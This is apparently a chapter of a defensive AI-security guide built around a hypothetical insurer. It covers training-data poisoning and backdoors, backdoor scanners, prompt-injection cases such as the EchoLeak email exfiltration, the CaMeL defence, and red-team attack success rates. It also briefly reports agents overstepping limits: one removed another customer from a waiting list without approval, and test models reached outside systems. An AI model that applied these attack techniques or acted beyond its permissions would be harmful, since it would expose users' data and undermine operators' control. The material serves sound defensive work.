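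Friedman and Leiserson (2026) argue in *Driving AI Transparency* that the G7 elements can hardly serve as a minimum because they are not mandatory. They also consider some fields, such as "security controls", too open-ended for different firms to fill in consistently. CycloneDX and SPDX can both represent models and datasets, but there is no broad agreement on which details producers must supply. Friedman and Leiserson suggest a shorter list and want producers to mark missing information as unknown. "Unknown" will be a common entry because many large developers treat their training data as a trade secret.

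Public model pages often contain too little information for a good AI bill of materials. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used an automatic tool to generate bills for 97,940 models on Hugging Face. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100. The tool filled in every field its format requires, but only about 20% of the model-card section, which covers topics such as limitations and evaluation. It found named datasets for 38,542 models, or 39%.

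The tool may have missed some of the information. Three of the five fields in one category were empty for practically every model, which suggests that the tool could not find them or that Hugging Face pages have no standard place for them. A person reading the pages might therefore find more. Even a complete bill of materials would describe only what the system was built from, not how it behaves, and it could contain mistakes.

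### Why a small share of poisoned data can be enough

These checks don't show whether the text model learned something harmful in training. Developers might expect large datasets to protect a model, since a few malicious documents are a tiny share of all the text on the web. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

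The researchers trained language models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (also called weights), using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. For the two smallest sizes, they also trained models on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text and repeated each combination three times, which gave 72 models. The documents were meant to create a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain trigger phrase.

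The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model.

Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the data, for example 0.1%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, which trained on 260 billion tokens, that would mean about 155,000 documents, but the experiment needed only 250 of the same average length. Even if a developer could guarantee that 99.99% of the tokens were clean, the remaining 26 million would leave room for about 60 such attacks. As developers collect more text from more websites, an attacker gets more places to plant the same 250 documents.

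The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share in fine-tuning, when a developer trains an existing model further for a particular purpose. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model with between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples, and the extra clean data had little effect on the attack's success. *SilentCall* (2026) found that backdoors targeting agents also depend on the absolute number of poisoned examples.

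The pretraining experiments did not test whether the backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. The two behaviours tested were simple, and a backdoor that makes an agent steal data might need more examples. The largest model was also much smaller than today's leading ones, and the researchers did not try to get their documents into a real developer's dataset.

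The figure of 250 doesn't apply directly to the insurer's fraud model, which is a different kind of model trained on claims. The insurer could find its own figure by adding invented claims with an odd phrase to a copy of its data, retraining, and seeing how many it takes to lower the score of a false claim. If 40 are enough, the 300,000 honest claims in the dataset don't protect the model.

### Protecting the training data

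The insurer should record the source and date of every claim it uses for training, along with who labelled it and any later changes. If investigators uncover a fraud ring, the team can find all the ring's earlier claims, remove them and retrain. Developers who collect web text need the same details, because web addresses can change owners. The team should also keep a hash of the dataset behind each model version, and restrict who can change the data and the training server.

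These records are less useful to outsiders. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that there is no efficient way to tie records of training data cryptographically to the finished model. A developer can sign a list of datasets, but a customer can't verify from the weights that the developer used those datasets and no others.

Filtering removes suspicious examples before training. For the fraud model, the team could look for near-identical claims, or for unusual phrases that appear in unrelated policies, always with the label "honest". A filter has to catch almost all the planted examples, because the attack's success depends on how many get through. If an attacker plants 1,000 documents in a language model's training text, a filter that removes 70% leaves 300, more than the 250 that worked in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. A filter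 that removes 95% leaves 50, fewer than the 100 that failed in those experiments.

The insurer can also set aside some trusted data, such as 5,000 claims that two investigators have checked independently. It never uses these for ordinary training, and the people who handle the main dataset can't edit them. After each training round, the team compares the new model with the old one on the trusted claims. This can reveal a general loss of accuracy, but it will miss a backdoor if none of the claims contains the trigger.

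A second, simpler fraud model, trained only on another set of trusted claims, would help with that. The insurer could run both models on new claims and send an investigator any claim that the main model scores low and the simpler one scores high. Claims with the trigger would probably be among these, because the simpler model never learned the trigger. The simpler model will be less accurate, so investigators will also get many claims that it wrongly scored high.

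### Looking for backdoors in a finished model

The insurer can't inspect the downloaded text model's original training data, and ordinary tests are unlikely to include a backdoor's trigger. Researchers have therefore developed tools that look for signs of a backdoor inside the model.

Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner, which tries to reconstruct a backdoor's trigger, has produced one of the better results. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner identified 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. For six models with backdoors that made them write insecure code, which can take many forms, it recovered a working trigger in most but not all cases. The evaluated models had at most 14 billion parameters.

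If the scanner worked equally well on the insurer's text model, an all-clear would cut the probability of such a backdoor to about an eighth of its previous level, because the scanner missed 5 of 41. That reduction is useful, but it applies only to the kinds of backdoor the researchers tested. The false-alarm rate is also less certain than it looks, because they tested only 13 clean models. The true rate could be as high as 25%, at 95% confidence.

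Other methods provide clues without finding the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model that repeats a hostile sentence when a prompt starts with a marker containing the word "deployment". The method ranked prompts about deployment first, although none of them set off the backdoor. An investigator would learn where to look but would still lack proof of a backdoor.

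A backdoor may also be detectable as it activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites experiments in which simple classifiers used a model's internal activity to detect that it was about to misbehave. They scored above 99% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. However, researchers had built those models with known backdoors, and an unknown attacker's backdoor may look different. Specialised retraining has removed some backdoors without knowledge of the trigger, but ordinary safety training does not reliably remove them.

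Since no scan can rule out a backdoor, the insurer also needs a check that doesn't depend on the model. Investigators could examine 5% of low-scoring claims, chosen at random. If a fraud ring used a trigger to get 20 false claims a year past the model, the sample would have a 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, chance of including at least one. The investigators would still have to recognise the claim as false. If they did, the team could look for features it shared with other low-scoring claims, and use the records of source and date to find the training claims that created the backdoor.

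## Controlling access by people, programs and agents

The insurer can't rule out a backdoor in its fraud model or stop every prompt injection against its other two systems, so it has to limit who can access each model and which systems and data a model can reach if it goes wrong. ETSI requires developers and operators to evaluate their access controls and decide for themselves which measures are appropriate for interfaces, models, data and pipelines (the programs that prepare data and train models).

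### Weights, training data and pipelines

Someone who can copy the fraud model's weights can test false claims in private. Someone who can overwrite them can install a different model, and someone who can edit the training data or the training program can plant a backdoor. Few people need more than one of these rights. The data scientists need to read past claims and start training runs, but not to put models into production. The production server needs to read the weights but not the training data. ETSI makes part of this separation compulsory by requiring developers to train and tune models in dedicated environments and to keep non-public training data only there.

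ETSI asks for "proportionate protections" for confidential weights but does not specify them. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* describes protections at the upper end. A non-profit task force published this preliminary draft in March 2026 after working with security staff from leading AI developers. The draft assumes a state attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

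To withstand such an attacker, a developer would keep its most valuable models on a network with no outside connections. The weights would stay in "weight enclaves" within that network, each in a single building. An enclave runs only code that the developer has tested and signed, so researchers can't experiment inside it. Staff enter through interlocking double doors, at least two people with the highest clearance must always be present, and shielding keeps radio signals from leaking out.

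The draft also uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave an enclave. If the weights take up 2 terabytes and the hardware lets out 1 megabit a second, copying them would take about 185 days, even if nobody noticed the theft. The limit works only because the weights are much larger than the answers a model has to send out. The part of the fraud model that the insurer trained itself might take up only 50 megabytes, which could be copied in under seven minutes.

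These measures cost money and have other drawbacks. The task force concedes that developers might no longer be able to train one model across several sites, and that private companies may be unable to vet staff well enough without government help. It wrote the draft mainly for developers that are close to automating AI research, because states have strong reasons to steal their models.

A fraud ring trying to learn how an insurer scores claims would more likely use a stolen password or bribe an employee than mount a $1 billion attack. The insurer can make stolen passwords and bribery less effective by limiting access to a short list of named accounts, requiring a second login step and logging every copy. A second person should also approve any change to the production model or the training program, a simpler version of the task force's two-person rule. The insurer doesn't need to keep the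 downloaded text model secret, but it still has to protect its own copy from tampering.

### Who may call the model, and how often

People without access to the weights can still learn about a model by querying it. ETSI requires developers who offer an interface to outside customers to limit attacks through it, such as by capping the rate of queries. The fraud model has no outside customers, but the insurer can apply the same idea internally. Only the claims system should be able to call the model. An employee who is helping a fraud ring could still enter draft claims to see how they score, so most staff should see only whether a claim goes to an investigator.

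Suppose a thief needs 200,000 queries to train a good imitation of the model, and the claims system normally makes 500 a day. With a cap of 1,000 a day, the thief could use at most the remaining 500 and would need 400 days. Using all 500 would also double the model's normal traffic, which somebody should notice.

A cap does much less against prompt injection. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* found that ten attempts can be enough, and a customer could send the assistant ten messages in a few minutes without exceeding any reasonable limit. The assistant's cap mainly protects the insurer from a huge bill and from attackers who try to overload the service.

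### Which documents the model may read

Many assistants answer questions by searching a collection of documents and adding the results to the model's prompt. The search should check the user's permissions, because once a document is in the prompt, only the model's behaviour prevents it from appearing in the answer. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking.

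The insurer has already decided that its assistant may see only the logged-in customer's policy. To enforce this, the software around the model takes the customer number from the login session and ignores any number in the model's request. If a customer gets the model to request a neighbour's policy, the database returns the customer's own. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) suggests the same approach for a furniture shop's chatbot, which should have no access to other customers' data at any time during the session.

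For a staff tool, the equivalent rule is that the model may read only what the employee may read. The rule is necessary but doesn't stop an attack by an outsider whose text ends up in the same prompt as confidential files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyses such a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office software. The attacker only had to send an email. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve the email together with internal documents, follow the instructions hidden in the email, and leak confidential text through an image address. The insurer's data-flow drawing showed the same route in its summariser.

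The attack got past Microsoft's filter for malicious instructions, its filter for outside links, and its list of sites from which images could load. Copilot only had to open files that the employee was allowed to read, so an audit of its permissions would have found nothing wrong. Researchers at Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both made it public in June. The flaw's severity rating was 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 in the US vulnerability database. Microsoft knew of no attack on customers that had used the flaw.

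*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes a related attack on ChatGPT's research agent, in which the request carrying the stolen data left from the supplier's servers, so the customer's own monitoring could miss it. Even if the insurer blocked remote images in its own email program, data could still leave through the supplier's servers.

### What an agent may do

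In the agencies' procurement scenario, an attacker uses a compromised minor tool to act with a purchasing agent's access. The contract system receives each request in the agent's name and checks only the agent's rights. Because the agent is allowed to change contracts, the system makes changes that neither the attacker nor the tool has the right to make. The agencies call this a "confused deputy", a weakness David C also sees in language models.

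The agencies' guidance also describes a simpler case, in which a firm gives an agent write access to every file on its computers so that it can install security patches. A malicious employee outside the IT group asks the agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, deleting records the employee had no right to delete.

The system should check the requester's permissions as well as the agent's, and allow only actions that both may take. For example, if the agent may delete firewall logs but the requester may not, the system should refuse a request to delete them.

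This check requires each agent to have a separate identity with its own cryptographic keys. A register lists every agent and its role, and other systems refuse any agent that isn't on it. If the minor tool in the procurement scenario had needed its own identity, it couldn't have sent requests directly in the agent's name, but it could still have fed the agent misleading text.

An agent's credentials should also be short-lived, and the agencies recommend that they expire when the job is done. If a token is valid for ten minutes, a thief who copies it has at most ten minutes to use it. The insurer could issue its assistant a new token for each conversation, valid only for that customer's policy.

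Software outside the model should check permissions at every call, because the requester, the task or the agent's rights may have changed since the last one. The agent should be able to use only verified versions of tools on an approved list, and it should be unable to extend its own rights. In the procurement scenario, the list alone would not have helped if it included the compromised tool, but a check at each call could have stopped the tool from approving payments.

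The agencies want a person to approve high-impact actions, and the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions these are. Approval should also be specific to one exact action. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, gives the example of a user, Alice, who approves a reply to an email. Her approval lets the agent send one message, but an instruction hidden in an earlier email makes the agent send private data first. This uses up the approval, so Alice's reply isn't sent. If her approval covers only the exact reply, the system blocks the message containing private data. Similarly, an insurance clerk should approve a particular new address for a particular policy, rather than "an address change".

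Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired reviewers may approve unsafe actions, and that even careful reviewers can miss data hidden in invisible characters. The insurer should therefore ask for approval only in a few cases, such as when a customer changes bank details.

These controls can still allow an action the user didn't request. Suppose a claims manager asks an agent to process the morning's mail, and one message contains a hidden instruction to pay an invoice. If the agent follows it, the system will allow the payment because both the manager and the agent are permitted to approve payments.

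### Why a system prompt is not an access control

Developers often try to close this gap in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. The insurer's prompt for its assistant might include "Never reveal another customer's policy". A prompt injection can override this instruction because the model processes it as text like any other, whereas a database permission gives the same result however someone words a request. The agencies add that agents may bypass such instructions to achieve their objectives, which can happen without an attacker.

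A designer can test whether a system depends on its prompt by imagining that an attacker wrote the prompt. If the attacker could then read a neighbour's policy, the insurer needs a control outside the prompt. A good prompt is still useful because it keeps the assistant on topic and may make attacks succeed less often.

### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that untrusted text must not be able to trigger any consequential action once an agent has read it. The simplest way to ensure this is to take away the agent's tools. Dongol describes an email summariser that knows a private account number and can fetch web pages. A hidden instruction in an email can make it fetch a web address containing the number. In a safer version, software outside the model withdraws web access as soon as the summariser reads the email.

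Dongol compares such an agent with an imaginary twin that has the same plan and restrictions but never obeys untrusted text, and counts the agent as secure if it leaks nothing that the twin wouldn't. Dongol proved, in a form that a computer can check, that an agent meets this standard if, by the time it first reads untrusted text, it has permanently lost every tool an injection could call. The proof covers injections that consist of a single tool call. It assumes that the moment at which the model obeys doesn't depend on any secret, and that the attacker can see the content and order of messages but not their exact timing.

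An agent that answers email needs to be able to send it, but it can commit to a list of actions before it reads anything untrusted. If an employee asks it to send today's schedule to a manager, it commits to reading the calendar and emailing the manager. Hidden text in a calendar entry can then change what the email says but can't add a step or change the recipient.

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, turns the plan into a program and uses two language models. The privileged model writes the program from the user's request, but never has access to the data that the program handles. The quarantined model processes untrusted text and returns values, but has no tools. Ordinary software then runs the program. According to *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), each value carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it. Before every tool call, the software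 checks these records against a policy written for that tool.

Suppose a clerk asks such an agent to send Anna Weber the repair estimate from the garage's latest email. The privileged model might write:

```
message  = latest_email(sender="garage")
estimate = quarantined_model("find the repair estimate", message)
address  = staff_directory("Anna Weber")
send_email(to=address, body=estimate)
```

An instruction in the email to forward the clerk's mailbox to a stranger has no effect, because no line of the program forwards mail and the quarantined model can't add one. The email can still make that model return a false estimate. If the clerk had asked the agent to send the estimate to an address given in the email, the record attached to the address would show that an outsider supplied it, and the policy could block the message.

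Researchers usually test such designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office and banking tasks while attackers plant instructions in the data. Tallam and Miller (2025), who work for a security vendor, put CaMeL's completion rate at 67% in *Operationalizing CaMeL*. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL three times on each of the 16 banking tasks. With GPT-5.2, it completed 66.7% of the runs when the policy checks were off and 37.5% when they were on. With another model, completion fell from 70.8% to 37.5%. Sixteen tasks are too few for precise figures, but the drop is large. CaMeL kept its two models apart in both settings, so the drop is due only to the policy checks.

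In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) compare protected agents with unprotected ones, though on harder work. They adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, and left out the policy checks. The protected agents kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models. Attackers could still steer them, for example with a fake cookie notice that led the agent down the wrong branch of its own plan.

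Simpler controls can cause a smaller loss of task utility. *Bounded Agents* (2026) enforces permissions outside the model at each tool call. It reports a loss of 8.6 percentage points in task utility on AgentDojo when the test simulated a person who approved some of the blocked actions.

In Garby and colleagues' completed runs, five of 622 attacks succeeded against CaMeL with the policy checks off, and none of 588 succeeded with them on. Separating the two models seems to provide most of the protection. However, these attacks are no longer a hard test, since *APPA* (2026) notes that frontier models resist AgentDojo's standard attacks without any defence. Two of the five successes came from a task that told the agent to follow a file's instructions exactly. The privileged model wrote a program that carried out whatever tool calls the file named, which gave control back to the file's author.

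The policy checks block so many tasks because useful work often depends on outside data. Girrens and Wang saw a similar drop in their system, from 53.0% of tasks completed to 29.0%. Their main example is an agent that pays an invoice. If a fraudster has changed the account number on the invoice, the agent can follow the right plan and still pay the wrong person, even though the invoice contains no hidden instruction. A policy that blocks payments to account numbers from outside data would stop the fraud but also stop the firm from paying new suppliers.

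Garby and colleagues' own system lets a program explicitly mark a value as trusted. It completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks, and attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill using the details in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. A record of where data came from cannot establish whether the user should have trusted that file. The insurer would do better to compare the account number with its own list of suppliers, and have a person call any supplier whose account number has changed.

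CaMeL also adds computation and maintenance work. Tallam and Miller estimate that it doubles the number of model calls, and that ten emails could take more than ten seconds to process at the speed of GPT-4. Somebody also has to write and maintain a policy for every tool, and a large firm may have hundreds of tools. Girrens and Wang point out that the protection is only as good as those policies. Garby and colleagues also found two leaks in CaMeL's tracking. In one, an attacker can infer a secret from a step that the program skipped, because CaMeL updates its records only for steps that run.

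CaMeL also assumes that the user's request is honest. It therefore suits a tool for the insurer's staff better than the customer assistant, whose user may be the attacker. For the customer assistant, the insurer can limit the model to a short list of actions, such as showing the customer's own policy, changing an address or calling a member of staff. The software around the model then enforces the limits on each action.

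### Should agents do only low-risk work?

In May 2026 guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They argue that standards and test methods are immature, so organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency.

Organisations have already moved beyond this advice. According to the opening of the same guidance, agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, where they support mission-critical work. Capable agents are useful for sensitive work, and if a firm forbids such use, staff may turn to unapproved tools instead. Under a strict reading, the insurer would have to switch off its assistant, because it handles personal records, and keep any agent away from claims that mention an injury.

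The rule is also based on an agent's task, but the possible harm depends largely on the agent's access. The calendar bot could read every meeting in the firm, even though its task sounds harmless. An agent that reads medical letters but can't send anything out, change a record or mislead a decision-maker may be less dangerous than the calendar bot.

In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described a case that supports the agencies' caution. To carry out a user's request, an agent removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's explicit approval, and it couldn't reverse the change. Managing a waiting list would probably have counted as low-risk work, so classifying tasks by risk might not have prevented the harm. A rule that the agent may change only the user's own booking would have prevented it.

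Newer models resist many known attacks, but this is weak evidence that wider use is safe, because attackers adapt. Dongol cites research in which adapted attacks got past twelve recent defences.

In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave more flexible advice, encouraging organisations to keep adopting AI and to start agents on clearly defined, lower-risk uses before expanding their autonomy and privileges. This is easier to follow than the rule from May, provided the firm judges risk by what would happen if the agent obeyed an attacker. The assistant may change addresses, because the insurer holds payments for five days afterwards and can correct the record. It shouldn't change bank details on its own, because the insurer may not get a payment back.

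### Redesigning the email summariser

The summariser's main flaw is that the same prompt can contain a stranger's email and confidential mail. If the model reads one message at a time and keeps nothing afterwards, a malicious email can leak only what its sender already knew. This restriction will make summaries of long discussions worse, because the model can no longer refer to earlier messages.

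The supplier has to make most of the changes. If it refuses, the insurer can still restrict which mailboxes the summariser reads, but it shouldn't rely on the €6,000 estimate of yearly losses from leaks, which assumed that every route for leaking data was closed. The summariser could still produce a false summary of an invoice after the redesign, so the table includes a rule for payments. The table assumes that the summariser currently uses each employee's own login.

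| Permission | Before | After | Who makes the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The employee's own login | A separate identity that can read only that employee's mail | Supplier |
| Credential | Valid until someone revokes it | Expires when the summary is finished | Supplier |
| Mail in one prompt | The new message and earlier ones from the mailbox | The new message only | Supplier |
| Medical letters | Allowed | Kept in a system without the summariser | Insurer |
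| Photographs and other images | The model may read them | Text only | Supplier |
| Web access from the supplier's servers | Unknown | Off before the model reads any message | Supplier |
| Images and links in summaries | Allowed; the email program loads images | Plain text only; the email program blocks remote images | Supplier and insurer |
| Sending, moving or deleting mail | No known ability, but no explicit block | The mail server refuses such requests from the summariser's identity | Supplier and insurer |
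| New tools and data sources | On as soon as the supplier releases them | Off until the responsible manager approves them | Supplier and insurer |
| Payments based on a summary | A clerk may pay | The clerk reads the original invoice, and a second person approves the exact amount and account | Insurer |

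## Testing an AI system for vulnerabilities

The permissions in that table protect the insurer only if the software enforces them. Red teaming tests this by attacking the system as an adversary would. ETSI requires testing but lets developers and operators choose the tests.

### The order of the tests

It makes sense to test the ordinary software first, then the model alone, and finally the complete system with its real tools and permissions.

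A scanner checks the ordinary software by comparing the installed packages with lists of known flaws and searching the code for forgotten passwords. A penetration tester then tries to break in by hand. With the assistant, the tester might log in as one customer and request another customer's policy directly from the insurer's server, bypassing the model. These tests are cheap and usually give the same result when repeated. They also find flaws that would make the later tests pointless.

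Testing the model alone helps the insurer choose between models and spot an unusually weak one. Staff send the assistant's model the insurer's instructions together with malicious text, without connecting any real tools. They can also run a public benchmark, such as Inspect Evals' free version of *AgentDojo*. Frontier models already resist its standard attacks, so passing is weak evidence of security, but failing would be a good reason to pick another model.

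To test the fraud model, the data scientists can take 200 claims that investigators have proved false, reword or split each one, and count how many then get a low fraud score. ETSI also recommends that developers check whether a model's outputs let users reconstruct its training data or other non-public details.

To test the complete system, the insurer sets up a copy of the assistant with invented customers and the same permissions as the real one. Testers plant text wherever the data-flow diagram shows that outsiders' text can enter, such as a garage's note in a policy record. They look for the effect in the database and network logs rather than in the chat, because a hijacked agent can still give a normal-looking answer. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* describes a competition in which, for most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful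 action and hid it from the user. In one scenario, the attacker had to make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

In one useful test of the complete system, a tester takes the model's place and sends the surrounding software every kind of request that a hijacked model could make, such as one to change a neighbour's policy. The software should always refuse them.

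The threat model determines which attacks to try. A published list of attacks can help testers notice any that the threat model omits. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) lists 19 attacker objectives and 40 techniques, and suggests that firms choose among them by business priority, industry and system design.

Testers need an isolated environment and short-lived credentials that can be revoked quickly, as the Australian guidance *Securing AI testing environments* recommends. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which a misconfiguration left Claude models connected to the internet, and the models gained access to other organisations' real systems.

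### Why a model's score does not transfer to the product

A supplier's test result applies to the model in the supplier's own set-up, and several things change when a customer builds a product on that model.

Tools are the most important part to test. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) analyses web browsers with built-in agents. Each tool, such as one that fetches a page or reads a file, moves data between zones that deserve different levels of trust, which often creates a data path the designers did not intend. The summariser's leak through image addresses is one such path. It depends on the email program loading images, so testing the model alone would not find it.

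How often attacks succeed also depends on how the model acts. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that none of 200 attempts succeeded in a constrained coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the figure was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

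Some published scores include protections that a customer may not get. In an earlier test of browser agents, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment. About 8.0% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 alone, compared with 1.4% when the company's improved safeguards were on. A firm that rents the model without those safeguards should start from the 8.0% figure. A score may also cover more than one model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 explains that the company's injection tests reflect what users of its products encounter, including cases where a safety filter blocks a request and an older model answers instead.

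A product can also be safer than its model, as the summariser would be after its redesign, so a mediocre model score is not a reason to reject a product that limits the model well.

### Rented and embedded systems

What the insurer can test, and whose permission it needs, differs between its three systems.

| | Fraud-scoring model | Customer-reply assistant | Email summariser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software | All of it | The insurer's own software, but not the supplier's servers | The insurer's email program and settings |
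| Model alone | Yes, including its weights | Through queries | No, only through the product |
| Complete system | A copy of the claims system | A copy with invented customers | A test mailbox with invented mail |
| Who must permit it | The insurer's management | Management, and the supplier if its terms restrict such tests | Management, and the supplier for anything that targets its servers |

In most countries, breaking into a computer without permission is a crime even if the intruder means well. The insurer can authorise attacks only on systems it controls. The tester should have a signed document that names the systems, accounts and dates, rules out certain methods (such as overloading a server), and gives a phone number to call to stop the test.

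A model supplier's terms may forbid malicious prompts, or its filters may suspend an account that sends hundreds of them. The insurer should ask the supplier for permission before testing and use a separate account, so that a suspension doesn't take the live assistant offline. ETSI requires both developers and operators to publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities, and some suppliers use theirs to state what outsiders may test without asking.

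Even with an embedded feature, a buyer can learn something about the supplier's side. The insurer, for example, still doesn't know whether the summariser's model can reach the web. To find out, it could email its test mailbox a message containing a web address on a server it runs. If the supplier's servers visit the address while summarising the message, the request will appear in the insurer's log.

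### What an attack success rate measures

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed. It means little unless the reader knows the attacker's goal, prior knowledge, number of attempts, and ability to learn from failures. Some of the best evidence on these test conditions comes from two sets of experiments in 2025, on models and defences that are now old.

In January 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. It describes tests of an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo's four simulated settings: office work, travel, workplace chat and banking. An attack succeeded if the agent carried out the malicious task planted in its data.

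#### The goal

CAISI examined five malicious tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing the user's files and demanding a ransom. On average, 57% of attacks succeeded, but the success rate and the harm varied widely by task. Running a malicious script was easy to trigger and very damaging. The insurer therefore needs a separate rate for each goal, because it could learn little about "reveal the system prompt" or "change a customer's address" from an average of the two.

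#### The attacker's knowledge

An attacker might have a model's weights, see only its scores, or see only its replies, and may or may not know what defences surround it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested a defence called MELON. It runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's and raises an alarm if both runs make the same tool calls. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about MELON, and 95% when the attacker knew exactly how it worked.

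The insurer should give its testers a full description of its defences, because a criminal could learn about them from former employees or from documentation that suppliers publish. The testers don't need the weights of the assistant's model, because a criminal is unlikely to have them.

#### The number of attempts

When CAISI tried each of the five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 would almost always succeed. The average reached only 80% because some tasks were much harder than others, and repetition helped little with those. Testers therefore have to measure the success rate for 25 attempts, because they can't calculate it from the average rate for one.

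The measured success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Participants in the competition made 271,588 attempts, looked at the agent's response each time, and submitted 67,634 of those attempts for judging. The judges accepted 8,648. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* divides successes by all attempts, which gives an overall rate of 3.2%. Dividing by submissions would have given 12.8%.

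#### The ability to adapt

Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted the known attacks much better than the previous version, and the strongest of these attacks succeeded only 11% of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model on a random selection of the office tasks and tested them on office tasks they had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about the agent's environment.

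In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences with attacks that adapted to each one. Against most of the defences, these attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. In the original tests, attacks on most of them had success rates near zero, because the developers had used fixed lists of old attacks or weak automated ones.

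| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks parts of the text so that the model can tell which to trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on example attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate detector looks for malicious text | Above 90% |
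| PIGuard | A detector of the same kind | 71% |
| MELON | Compares two runs of the agent | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The fixed attacks in AgentDojo succeeded in as few as 1% of attempts against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and in 2% against MetaSecAlign. A buyer who saw only those figures would have thought all three defenses were excellent.

The rates in the table come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defences. Nasr and colleagues also gave themselves plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether an attack could succeed, not what resources it would take. An attacker with fewer resources would succeed less often. They still consider detectors worth having, because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks. None of the 12 defences limits what an agent can do in the way that CaMeL does, so the results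 don't count against controls outside the model.

### Results for current models

Models released in 2026 resist injection far better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. Most of the published figures come from Anthropic, which has reported results on a benchmark run by the security firm Gray Swan, with 37 scenarios based on attacks from public competitions. The Decoder gives the rates after 15 attempts for four Claude models, and a separate result for browser agents. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, quotes a figure for coding agents from Anthropic's June system card. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones in OpenAI's tests.

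| Model | Test of indirect injection | Attack success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 2.8% | The Decoder |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 2.6% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
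| Claude Fable 5 | Coding agent, adaptive attacker, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's own test | 2.87% | Cross |

GPT-6 Sol's 2.87% and Fable 5's 2.8% can't be compared because the two companies used different tests. If attempts were independent, a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts would mean about 0.13% per attempt.

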